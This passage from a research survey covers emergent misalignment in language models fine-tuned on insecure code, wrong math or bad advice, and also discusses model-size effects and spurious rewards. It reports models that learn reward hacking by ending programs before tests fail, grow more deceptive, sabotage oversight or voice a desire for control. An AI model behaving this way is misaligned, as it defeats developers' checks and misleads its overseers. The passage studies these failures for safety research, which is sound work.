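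| Overall | 0.233 | −0.023 |

The controls hardly moved, so fine-tuning on these subjects was harmless in itself. The deception figure needs some care, because a modest rise counts as a large shift when a model has little room to get worse. The test pressures a model to deny a fact it has been given, and the original models already did so in 40% to 70% of cases. Gemma-4-31B's rate rose by only 12 percentage points, from 70% to 82%, but this counts as a shift of about 0.4.

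The exception among the controls was Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code, which had an overall shift of 0.275, while no other control in the study exceeded 0.090. Secure code was also the only control without matching prompts. Each model had only one training run per dataset, so the result could be due to chance, or this model may be unusually easy to disturb, since it also shifted most on the flawed datasets. Training on secure code changed the eight behaviours little in the other seven models, which is among the most direct evidence on whether code tuning alone makes a model misbehave.

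Insecure code itself had surprisingly little effect. The average misalignment rate of the eight models trained on it rounds to 0.00 on the eight questions from the original study, but their scores on the discrimination test shifted by 0.18. Each prompt in that test describes two people and asks a question that the description does not settle, so the right answer is that there is not enough information. A model that only became more willing to guess would sometimes pick the stereotype and look prejudiced. Ministral may also account for part of the shift, since its secure-code control got worse too.

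The wrong math solutions had a similar effect. The average rate on the eight original questions was again 0.00, but deception shifted by 0.31. This fits the simpler explanation, because a model that has learned to give wrong answers might also deny a fact it has just read. But Wang and colleagues' wrong math made GPT-4o endorse harmful or illegal acts, which is harder to explain as a habit of giving wrong answers. The two studies used different models and math data, so the reason for the discrepancy is unknown.

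EMERGE also checks whether the models simply became less able. Each model took tests of science knowledge, grade-school math and instruction following, excluding any test on the subject it was trained on. Models trained on flawed answers lost an average of 1.36 percentage points, while the controls gained 0.14. Across all runs, lost ability correlated only weakly with the shifts in hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination (between −0.04 and −0.27). Training on wrong math solutions lowered grade-school math scores by 22.6 points but changed the other two scores by less than a point.

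Lost ability matters more for some models. Ministral, the most susceptible model, lost 6.7 points on average, so Domingues and colleagues warn that part of its shift may not be misalignment. Coherence also fell, by 26.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B, and EMERGE's scores cover only coherent answers. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed on any dataset, possibly because the low-rank adapter left much of its unusual architecture untouched. A near-zero score may therefore reflect the training method rather than the model's robustness.

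A single misalignment rate does not show most of these differences. The rate on the eight original questions follows the overall shift fairly closely (rank correlation 0.84), but among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

### Cheating during reinforcement learning

A code model can learn bad behaviour even if nobody writes insecure answers for it to train on. During reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on programming tasks, models can sometimes learn reward hacking, which means passing the tests without solving the problem, for example by ending the program before any test can fail.

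In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic told models about ways to cheat, either in the prompt or in extra training documents, and then trained them on programming tasks whose tests had those loopholes. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in evaluations unrelated to the tasks. Later chat training did not remove the misbehaviour in every context.

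A countermeasure called inoculation prompting resembles the educational control. The developer states during training that exploiting the tests is allowed, so that cheating no longer implies bad intent. Anthropic has used it in training its own models. Dubiński and colleagues tested it in supervised fine-tuning on insecure code and two other datasets. The method prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but prompts resembling the statement used in training could bring the misalignment back, even when they meant the opposite. The problem was smaller when the model trained on its own outputs, as it does in reinforcement learning.

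Wang and colleagues found a milder result when they trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. It gave no misaligned answers to their main set of questions, but it became more deceptive, hallucinated more and was more likely to sabotage oversight. In another experiment, they rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for insecure code or bad advice, and it became broadly misaligned. In supervised training, the flawed answers come from another model told to be wrong, so they might carry subtle traces of that instruction that help explain the effect. But a reward, which is just a number and carries far less information, was enough to make o3-mini misaligned.

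For ordinary RLVR, the risk seems to depend on how easily a model can pass the checker without solving the task. Code gives a model many ways to do this because the model's own program runs alongside the tests, while a math problem with a known final answer probably gives it fewer.

### The persona explanation

Wang and colleagues explain the spread from flawed answers to general malice in terms of characters learned in pretraining. Pretraining text contains many kinds of speaker, including villains and people who give bad advice as a joke, and a model has to predict them all. Fine-tuning on flawed answers strengthens whichever characters would give such answers, including the rest of their behaviour.

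A toy calculation shows how little evidence this might take. If a model's output blends a helpful character and a malicious one, the odds might start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the helpful one. If the malicious character is twice as likely to write each vulnerable program in the training data, ten examples multiply its odds by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, making the two about equally likely. If a teacher has asked for the vulnerable code, both characters are equally likely to write it, so the odds don't change. Real training does not update odds in this way, but the example explains why the educational control could have such different results even though its answers contain the same code.

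The evidence comes from GPT-4o's internal activations. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks these activations into a very large number of features, each active on relatively few inputs. They looked for features that became more active after training on wrong answers, then added or subtracted them to see which ones changed the model's behaviour. The feature with the strongest effect is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. In the mixing experiment, its activity rose when only 5% of the code was insecure, well below the share at which the model's answers to the test questions showed any misalignment.

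Features for the normal assistant also weakened. According to OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the feature that lost the most activity responds most strongly to the marker at the start of an assistant's reply. Restoring it lowered the misalignment score below 1% in all the misaligned models, without making them incoherent. Adjusting many of the weakened features could repair a misaligned model but did little to make the original one misbehave. These features seem to protect against misalignment, while the persona features drive it.

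In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) used average differences in activations to find a single misalignment direction in each fine-tuned model. The directions from different datasets were very similar, mostly with a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. If one direction underlies all emergent misalignment, a developer could look for it after any fine-tune, whether on code, math or medicine.

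### The case for closeness to the training data

Li and colleagues dispute this. They argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, in which a model misbehaves most on prompts that resemble its training data. They measured the resemblance before any fine-tuning took place, as the distance

$$d(x) = 1 - \cos(h_x, \mu)$$

where $h_x$ is the original model's activation at the end of prompt $x$ and $\mu$ is the average activation over the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the models and had GPT-5.4 rate how harmful their answers were to 822 prompts from real chatbot users. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, distance and harmfulness had an average rank correlation of −0.73. In the original models it was only −0.07, so the pattern came from the fine-tuning.

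The figure overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, averaged them in groups of up to 20 and calculated the correlation between the groups, which removes most of the noise. If the correlation for single prompts is $r$ and the remaining variation is random, the correlation between groups of $k$ prompts is

$$r_{\text{group}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1-r^2)/k}}$$

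With $k = 20$, a single-prompt correlation of about −0.22 is enough to produce their average linear correlation of −0.72. They also reported the best layer for each model, though the pattern appeared in many layers. Distance is clearly related to misbehaviour, but it leaves most of the variation between prompts unexplained.

Distance also failed to predict the effect of small changes in wording. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question hardly changes its meaning, but the average harmfulness of answers to the same question varied by 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. A direction fitted to the harmfulness scores predicted these changes better, with correlations from 0.53 to 0.75. Swings this large are also a reason to distrust any misalignment rate based on eight questions in a single wording.

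### What the format changes

Li and colleagues tested how the format of training data affects misalignment. They rewrote bad medical advice as Python functions that return the wrong result, and did the same with a dataset of unpopular tastes in music and art, which can also cause emergent misalignment. They also turned insecure code into conversations in which the assistant recommends the insecure method. The code format alone reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5% compared with the conversational format.

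This supports the idea that code is very different from the open-ended questions in the usual tests, and that this difference prevents some of the damage. But the rewriting changed the content as well as the layout. In the original example, the assistant leaves a dot unescaped and does not mention it. In the conversational version, it tells the user that escaping the dot would be needless fussiness. Talking someone out of a safety measure may imply worse intentions than making a mistake without mentioning it, and the persona explanation would also predict more misalignment from the conversational version.

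Li and colleagues then compared the misalignment directions of models trained on different data.

| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
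| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The high similarity that Soligo and colleagues found between misalignment directions holds when both datasets are conversational, but largely disappears when one is code. The directions also had different effects in an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own misalignment direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised the rate to 15.28%. A developer who looked for the advice direction in a code model could therefore miss the misalignment, or could increase it by removing the wrong direction.

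The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues also found that the insecure-code model differed from the others in its mix of active features and its misbehaviour. It was more likely to express a desire for control or to violate privacy, and less likely to give harmful advice. Two models can also share a feature even if their overall directions barely match. If each direction consists of a shared part of length 1 and an unrelated part of length 2, their cosine similarity is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. This would explain the low similarities, but not why removing the code direction made the medical model worse.

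Li and colleagues' strongest argument against a general evil persona is a comparison with models that were told to be evil. For those models, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was only −0.08, against −0.75 for fine-tuned models on the same prompts. But the correlation varied widely between the models told to be evil. It was +0.69 for Gemma-3-27B and −0.66 for Olmo, whose fine-tuned version had nearly the same correlation (−0.65). The comparison shows that fine-tuning often has a different effect from telling a model to play a role. Fine-tuning could still strengthen an evil persona mainly in contexts like the training data, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their results.

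### The two 32B Qwen models

Li and colleagues' 12 combinations include both models from the opening puzzle, but with different data. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations, for three passes each. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct only on insecure code, for one pass. The code model followed the general pattern, with a correlation of −0.64 between distance and harmfulness on an unfiltered set of prompts, almost the same as Olmo's after insecure code. Any difference between the two Qwen models could come from the flawed data or the length of training rather than the earlier specialisation in code. Researchers would have to fine-tune both models on the same flawed data and the same benign controls to find out whether that specialisation makes a model more or less prone to emergent misalignment.

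## Whether the effect depends on model size

The two Qwen2.5 models in the opening puzzle are the same size, so comparing them cannot show whether code training would affect a 7B model less, or a model with hundreds of billions of parameters more. In the regression from the opening section, the interaction coefficient $d$ measures how the effect of code training ($D$) changes with size ($S$), while $b$ is the average effect across sizes. Estimating $d$ requires at least four scores, one for each version at each of two sizes.

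### A two-by-two table with an empty cell

The larger of the two concept-injection studies tested the chat model at six sizes but the code model at only one. Its net detection scores, in percentage points, fill three of the table's four cells.

| | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | +41.1 | −48.8 (+20.0 without refusals) |
| Code | $x$ (not measured) | +58.5 |

Let $S$ be −½ for 14B and ½ for 32B. Then $d$ is the effect of code training at 32B minus its effect at 14B, and $b$ is the average of the two effects:

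$$d = (58.5 + 48.8) - (x - 41.1) = 148.4 - x$$

$$b = \frac{(58.5 + 48.8) + (x - 41.1)}{2} = \frac{x + 66.2}{2}$$

Net detection cannot exceed 100, so $d$ is at least 48.4 no matter what the 14B code model would score. The effect of code training therefore seems certain to grow with size, although the study measured it at only one size.

That certainty comes from the scoring rule, which counts the 32B chat model's many refusals as failures. Without refusals, $d$ is $79.6 - x$ and $b$ is $(x - 2.6)/2$, and either can be positive or negative. (The 14B chat model refused in only 0.2% of trials, so its score stays about the same.)

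| If the 14B code model scored | Effect at 14B | Effect at 32B | Average effect $b$ | Interaction $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −41.1 | +38.5 | −1.3 | +79.6 |
| 41.1 | 0 | +38.5 | +19.3 | +38.5 |
| 79.6 | +38.5 | +38.5 | +38.5 | 0 |
| 95 | +53.9 | +38.5 | +46.2 | −15.4 |

All four rows fit the published data equally well. A positive $d$ is only a guess, but it is the more likely one, because a score above 79.6 would be more than 20 points higher than any model's score in the study.

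Testing more models of the same size would not show whether the effect depends on size. The study also tested a 32B code model further trained on insecure code, which scored +55.0, but this result is not evidence about 14B models. Qwen has released a 14B code model, so anyone with the study's code could measure $x$.

Even then, $S$ would reflect more than the number of parameters. The chat models refused in about 20% of trials at 0.5B and 1.5B, 3% at 3B and 7B, almost none at 14B and 44% at 32B. Chat training evidently had different effects at different sizes, and those differences would appear in the regression as effects of size. Data from only two sizes also cannot show whether the effect changes steadily with size or suddenly at some threshold.

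### Floors, ceilings and the choice of scale

An interaction can also appear or disappear because of how the test measures the outcome. A model that already scores near the maximum has little room to improve. On the concept "silence", the 14B chat model's net detection was already +79, so code training could have added at most 21 points. Scores at the minimum hide differences too. In the smaller and stricter concept-injection study, the chat models named no concepts at any of the six sizes, so the test could not show whether some came closer than others.

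Less extreme scores raise a similar problem. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit. Suppose domain tuning raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 1 in both a small and a large model.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Score before | 50% | 90% |
| Score after | 73% | 96% |
| Change in percentage points | +23 | +6 |
| Change in log-odds | +1 | +1 |

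In percentage points, the effect shrinks sharply with model size, but in log-odds there is no interaction. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) calls this kind of interaction "mechanical" because it comes only from the curve that converts log-odds into probabilities. Conversely, a gain of 5 points at both sizes shows no interaction in points, but in log-odds the gain is 0.20 for the small model and 0.75 for the large one.

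Whether two effects interact can depend on the scale used to measure them. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) gives the example of a lung cancer study in which smoking multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos by 10.2 and the two together by 43.1. If the effects multiplied, the combined figure would be 221, so there was a strong interaction on the multiplicative scale. If they added, it would be 30.9, which was consistent with the data. The additive scale suited the study's purpose of deciding whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking.

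Percentage points are the natural choice for a developer who wants to know how many more users will get a bad answer. Log-odds are more useful for judging whether training affected two models equally strongly. Readers can calculate both if a study publishes the scores before and after training at each model size.

The choice can change which of two real models looks more affected. Domingues and colleagues list these average deception rates after fine-tuning on flawed data. The log-odds are approximate because they are calculated from the average rates.

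| | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before fine-tuning | 56.4% | 70.3% |
| Rise in percentage points | 17.8 | 12.3 |
| Rise as a share of the room left | 0.408 | 0.425 |
| Rise in log-odds | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The smaller model changed more in points and log-odds, but the larger one changed slightly more as a share of the change that was possible. The table illustrates how the choice of scale affects which model appears to change more, but it can't isolate the effect of size because the two models come from different families.

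Different starting points can distort a size trend within one family too. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B that trained repeatedly on their own answers to harmful prompts, with the word "Excellent" as a cue. Harmful compliance rose more in larger models, by 64% and 65% on two benchmarks at 32B. But the smaller models complied more at the start, so they had less room to get worse. The 0.6B model's compliance fell. The 32B model ended close to the maximum, so its measured rise may underestimate the effect of the training.

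Rescaling cannot remove an interaction in which training helps at one size and hurts at another, because the effect has opposite signs on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. Berrington de González and Cox call this a qualitative interaction. Training on long math traces appears to be an example, since it lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score on graduate-level science but raised the scores of larger models in the same family. In the two-by-two table without refusals, the effect would reverse only if $x$ were below 41.1. When an effect reverses, its average across sizes may not describe the effect on any of the models.

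### Insecure code in models from 4B to 671B

The most direct test of whether the effect depends on model size comes from Schreiber and Goldstein, who fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and separate copies of each on secure code. They trained each open model for 43 steps on 5,400 examples, using two random seeds for all but one model. The models then completed each of 240 unfinished sentences three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each completion from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned.

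For each model, the table shows the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's, so the relationship between this difference and model size measures $d$. Here $D$ marks flawed code as opposed to sound code.

| Model | Size | Gap, seed 1 | Gap, seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | +3.06 | +4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | +1.34 | +2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | +1.02 | +1.21 |
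| GPT-4o | about 200B (estimate) | +2.38 | not run |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | +0.11 | +0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | +0.99 | +2.06 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | +0.33 | −0.37 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | +0.34 | +1.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30B | +0.29 | +0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | +0.22 | +0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | +0.07 | missing |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4B | −0.28 | +0.28 |

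Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, while three other open models did so with one. Across all 13 models, the gap in misalignment correlated with model size at 0.67 (p = 0.012) when measured by average score, and at 0.76 when measured by the share of badly misaligned answers.

The correlation between model size and the gap depends on the largest models. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o alone could account for it. Calculated from the gaps in the table, the correlation is 0.75 to 0.8 for all 13 models, somewhat above the published figure, and about 0.67 without those two. Removing all four models of 200B or more lowers it to about 0.3, which is weak evidence of any trend with only nine models left. Two of those four are versions of the same DeepSeek model, so the trend could partly reflect differences between model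 families. Size also leaves a lot of the variation unexplained, since the two 70B Llama models have average gaps of about 1.5 and zero.

The other predictor was the model's initial alignment. Models with higher initial scores lost more after training on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60), and controlling for size made no difference. Some of this is expected, because a model that starts with a high score has further to fall. Initial alignment also did not predict the gap between the copies trained on insecure code and those trained on secure code (a correlation of −0.15). Initial alignment therefore seems to indicate how easily any fine-tuning disturbs a model, more than how strongly the model reacts to flawed code.

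### Early stopping

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that the misalignment comes from training for too long. They saved copies of each open model as it was trained to write insecure code, then looked for the latest copy that was not significantly less aligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, these copies had already learned 93% of the task on average. Five had learned at least 90%, and the other two had learned 75% and 87%. OpenAI does not provide intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they lowered its learning rate instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

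"Not significantly less aligned" is a lenient standard, since a test of 720 completions can miss a small gap. The team also tested two of the early-stopped models with system prompts designed to bring out misbehaviour. Under three of these prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained model and 21–27% for the secure copy. Early stopping seems to have hidden its misalignment more than prevented it. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved much more like its secure copy.

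Overtraining doesn't fully explain the misalignment either. When the team fine-tuned the 12 open models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, on average after less than 40% of the total improvement in training loss. No model could learn 90% of the task before becoming misaligned. The correlation with model size was even higher, at 0.90. The misalignment probably came sooner and at every size because reckless medical advice is closer than insecure code to the test's questions about harm and safety.

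### Studies that found no such trend

Two other studies did not find that larger models become more misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein report that one of them, *The Devil in the Details* (Dickson, 2025), found that larger models tended to be less misaligned across sizes from 1B to 32B parameters, but the correlation (−0.63) was not significant (p = 0.07). The study's statistical power was 49.2%, so it had only about an even chance of detecting a real correlation of that size.

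Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size in eight models from 4B to 70B. In their results, the rank correlation between size and the overall shift is about −0.1. The shift also doesn't change consistently with size within model families. It was 0.236 for Qwen3-8B and 0.197 for Qwen3-32B, but 0.217 for Gemma-3 4B and 0.220 for Gemma-3 12B.

The range of model sizes tested explains much of the disagreement. Neither study included a model above 70B, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results show little trend below 200B. All three studies are compatible with a threshold above 100B, but a gradual rise too small to detect in smaller models would produce much the same results.

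Differences in training length could also create an apparent size effect. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 43, so most of its training came after it had nearly mastered the task. If larger models generally learn faster, training every model for the same number of steps overtrains the larger ones more. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Phi-4 and the two 32B Qwen2.5 models on several flawed datasets. In most cases, misalignment increased roughly with the logarithm of the fall in training loss. Changing the learning-rate schedule did not produce clearly better-aligned models at the same loss. A fairer test of size would therefore compare models at equal loss or equal mastery of the task. Domingues and colleagues used the same learning rate and one pass through the data for every model, which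 does not ensure that loss or mastery is equal.

The dataset also matters. James Chua and colleagues found in *Thought Crime* (2025) that insecure code caused no misalignment in Qwen3-32B, while bad medical data caused it in about 42% of answers, as Schreiber and Goldstein report. The medical data caused misalignment in only 0–9% of Qwen3-8B's answers. Domingues and colleagues found Qwen3-8B slightly more affected than Qwen3-32B, but they averaged over 13 datasets, only one of which was insecure code, and such an average can hide a size trend on a single dataset.

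Finally, results from a single training run are noisy. Llama-3.1-70B's gap doubled from one seed to the other, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's gap changed sign. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset once, and their confidence intervals account only for the choice of test prompts. A difference as small as the one between 0.236 and 0.197 could easily reverse with another seed.

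The trend compares flawed code with sound code, so it doesn't show that ordinary code tuning becomes riskier as models grow. Sound code had a small and mixed effect on GPT-4o. The model's alignment score fell from 91.8% to 90.4%, while its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 75.5% to 83.0%. Secure code also had little effect on the smaller models that Domingues and colleagues tested, apart from one 14B model.

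### Size trends for the other outcomes

The evidence on size differs greatly between outcomes.

| Outcome | What is known about size |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Long math traces help only if the base model is capable enough, and the gains do not rise steadily with size |
| Calibration | The reasoning version was worse calibrated in the 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 pairs and better in the much larger DeepSeek pair, but the training methods also differed |
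| Self-report | No study has compared code and chat models at more than one size |
| Emergent misalignment | Insecure code had more effect on models above 200B, with no clear trend below that |

For self-report, even the trend among general models is uncertain. In the larger concept-injection study, the chat models' net detection rose from 3B to 14B, but whether it rose from 3B to 7B depends on the measurement scale. The 7B model passed more trials with an injection than the 3B model (39.8% versus 33.9%) but also had more false positives (8.5% versus 5.5%). The log-odds of a pass minus the log-odds of a false positive fell from 2.18 at 3B to 1.96 at 7B.

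In *Latent Introspection*, Llama-3.3-70B scored at most 0.92 bits at identifying injected concepts, lower than either the 32B code model or the 72B Qwen chat model. The comparison doesn't settle whether the effect depends on size, because Llama is from a different model family and the researchers used an injection strength of 2.5 for it and 10 for the 72B Qwen model.

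## What comparisons between sibling checkpoints can show

Sibling checkpoints are released models that share a base model or an architecture but had further training on different data. Researchers can compare two of them without training a model themselves, so most of the direct evidence on code models and self-report comes from such pairs. However, siblings also differ in ways other than the domain of their data.

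### What differs besides the domain

The Qwen2.5 chat and code models differ in at least six other ways, and many other released siblings differ in several of them.

| Difference | How it could bias the result | A check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tokens | More training of any kind can improve a model or make it forget | Train another copy on as many tokens of general text |
| Learning-rate schedule | Restarting at a high rate can damage old abilities, and finishing at a low rate can raise scores | Give that copy the same schedule |
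| Instruction data | A model tuned mostly on code may lose points for answering ordinary questions in an odd format | Give both base models the same instruction tuning |
| Trained denials | A model that learned to deny inner states will report fewer than it can detect | Begin both models' answers with an affirmation, so that neither can refuse |
| Chat template | The markers around each message may suit one model better | Test both models with and without the template |
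| Training length | One run may have stopped in a temporary dip, and another may have gone on too long | Test several checkpoints from each run |

These biases can add up or cancel out. Extra training tokens might raise the code model's score on a test while its narrow instruction data lowers it, so even equal scores would not show that code training had no effect.

Qwen has also released the base versions of both 32B models, from before instruction tuning. Giving both the same chat tuning would remove the differences in instruction data, denials, template and length of post-training, and would take a tiny fraction of the compute needed for continued pretraining. The comparison still couldn't separate the effect of code from the effects of the extra tokens and their schedule.

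### Leaving out refusals

The 32B chat model's refusals are a seventh problem, because leaving them out changes which trials are compared. Suppose a chat model and a code model detect injected concepts equally well. When they answer, both pass 10% of trials with weak injections and 60% of trials with strong ones, but the chat model refuses to answer in 60 of its 100 trials with weak injections.

| | Chat model | Code model |
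|---|---|---|
| Weak injections passed | 4 of 40 answered | 10 of 100 answered |
| Strong injections passed | 60 of 100 answered | 60 of 100 answered |
| Pass rate without refusals | 46% | 35% |
| Pass rate with refusals as failures | 32% | 35% |

Although the models have the same ability, leaving out refusals makes the chat model look 11 points better, and counting them as failures makes it look 3 points worse. But if a model tended to refuse exactly when it had detected something, leaving out refusals would remove many of its successes and could make it look worse than it is.

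Comparing the models separately at each injection strength solves the problem in this example, but refusals may also depend on the concept or the wording. Scoring both models only on trials that both answered, as Tu and colleagues do for factual questions, still limits the comparison to trials answered by the model that refuses more often. Their proposed reporting standard also requires the refusal rate.

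Once a model has refused some trials, its pass rate is best reported as a range. The chat model's pass rate is 32% if it would have failed every trial it refused, and 62% if it would have passed them all. The code model's 35% lies inside that range, so the two models can't be ranked from these data. They could be ranked with a new experiment that prevents refusals on every trial.

### Random rewards and the Qwen models

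Even a well-controlled result may hold in only one model family. In the best-known example, *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems with GRPO and replaced the correct reward with several worse ones. The table shows the gains they first reported on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
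| The most common answer among the model's own attempts | 27.1 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

In a Qwen model, random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Random rewards often produced no gain in Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. A team that tested only Qwen models could therefore have concluded that its new reward had improved the model's mathematics, when random rewards would have produced most of the same gain.

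Shao and colleagues explain the gain by a side effect of clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can move a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its old value. Random rewards push each probability up as often as down, so their effects cancel out on average. Clipping adds a small push back up when a probability has fallen too far and back down when it has risen too far. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and since it can reach both, neither push dominates. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push remains and training strengthens whatever the model already does most.

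One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math is reasoning in code, where the model writes a program as part of its solution without running it. The share of solutions containing such code rose from 65% to over 90% during training with spurious rewards. If this account is right, a model's earlier training on code can determine how it responds to later training on math.

### Memorised test problems

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer the simpler explanation that the Qwen models had already been trained on the test problems. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem and checked how often it completed the rest word for word.

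| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 21.2% | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 33.7% | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of each problem. Both Qwen models scored zero on the two tests published after their release, so a general ability to guess how math problems end cannot explain the result.

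The first two columns matter most for sibling comparisons. The math version had memorised far more of MATH-500 than the general version had, so part of its lead on old math tests may come from recall. It led by six points on Huan and colleagues' math average, which includes both MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

The problem also affects newer models. When Tu and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B-Base the first 80% of each problem, it answered 58.2% of MATH-500 correctly and none of AIME 2025. Huan and colleagues and Ren and colleagues both used this model for their controlled experiments, so recall may have inflated the math gains they found. This doesn't give a reason to doubt their results on science or instruction following. Tu and colleagues ran the same test on factual questions and found no consistent advantage for Qwen, so the memorisation seems specific to math.

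Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, with expressions of up to 20 steps, that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, while random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500. But the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in kind and difficulty. Random rewards might help only on problems that a model can already mostly solve, which would be consistent with the slight gains on five-step problems disappearing on ten-step ones.

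The chat template explains another part of the gain. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official template greatly lowered the base models' scores on MATH-500, so much of the apparent improvement from reinforcement learning only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection after comparing the scores in *Spurious Rewards* and other papers with official or standardised results. They argue that a model whose reasoning has improved should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples.

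### Later attempts to explain the gains

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and random rewards often worked better without it. Random rewards also helped a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but then training became unstable and the score collapsed. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve in the same way.

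Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models benefit and weak ones do not, whether or not the models have memorised the test. But the Llama result is weak evidence against contamination, because they also report contamination on MATH-500 in both the base model and the teacher.

Their mathematical model has a further problem. Suppose $n_c$ of a group of $G$ attempts are correct. Compared with correct rewards, random rewards lose an average of

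$$\frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}$$

in reward for the correct attempts, measured relative to the group's average. With 12 correct attempts out of 16, the loss is 3, and with 4 out of 16 it is also 3. In both cases, that is the entire advantage that correct rewards would have given. Random rewards therefore do not favour correct answers on average, however strong the model is. The formula can help explain why training is steadier when nearly all attempts are correct, but not why a strong model improves.

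Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training on spurious rewards. Copying activations from the trained model into the original reproduced much of the accuracy gain, and they traced the decisive step to layers 18 to 20. Strengthening or weakening particular neurons there raised or lowered accuracy on contaminated tests. Llama-3.1-8B showed no comparable pattern. However, the researchers counted every question that changed from wrong to right as leaked, which assumes part of what they wanted to show. On LiveMathBench, which the model had not memorised, the small gains came on the same questions under correct, incorrect and random rewards. Yan, Li and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to set out its solutions better.

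The newest reply, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), shows that memorised answers are not necessary for a gain. It reports results from training successive checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B with random rewards on synthetic arithmetic problems. The average gain was 4.3 points at the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens. It was 26.8 points after another 5 billion tokens (0.13% more) of mid-training, a stage with a more selective and task-focused data mixture.

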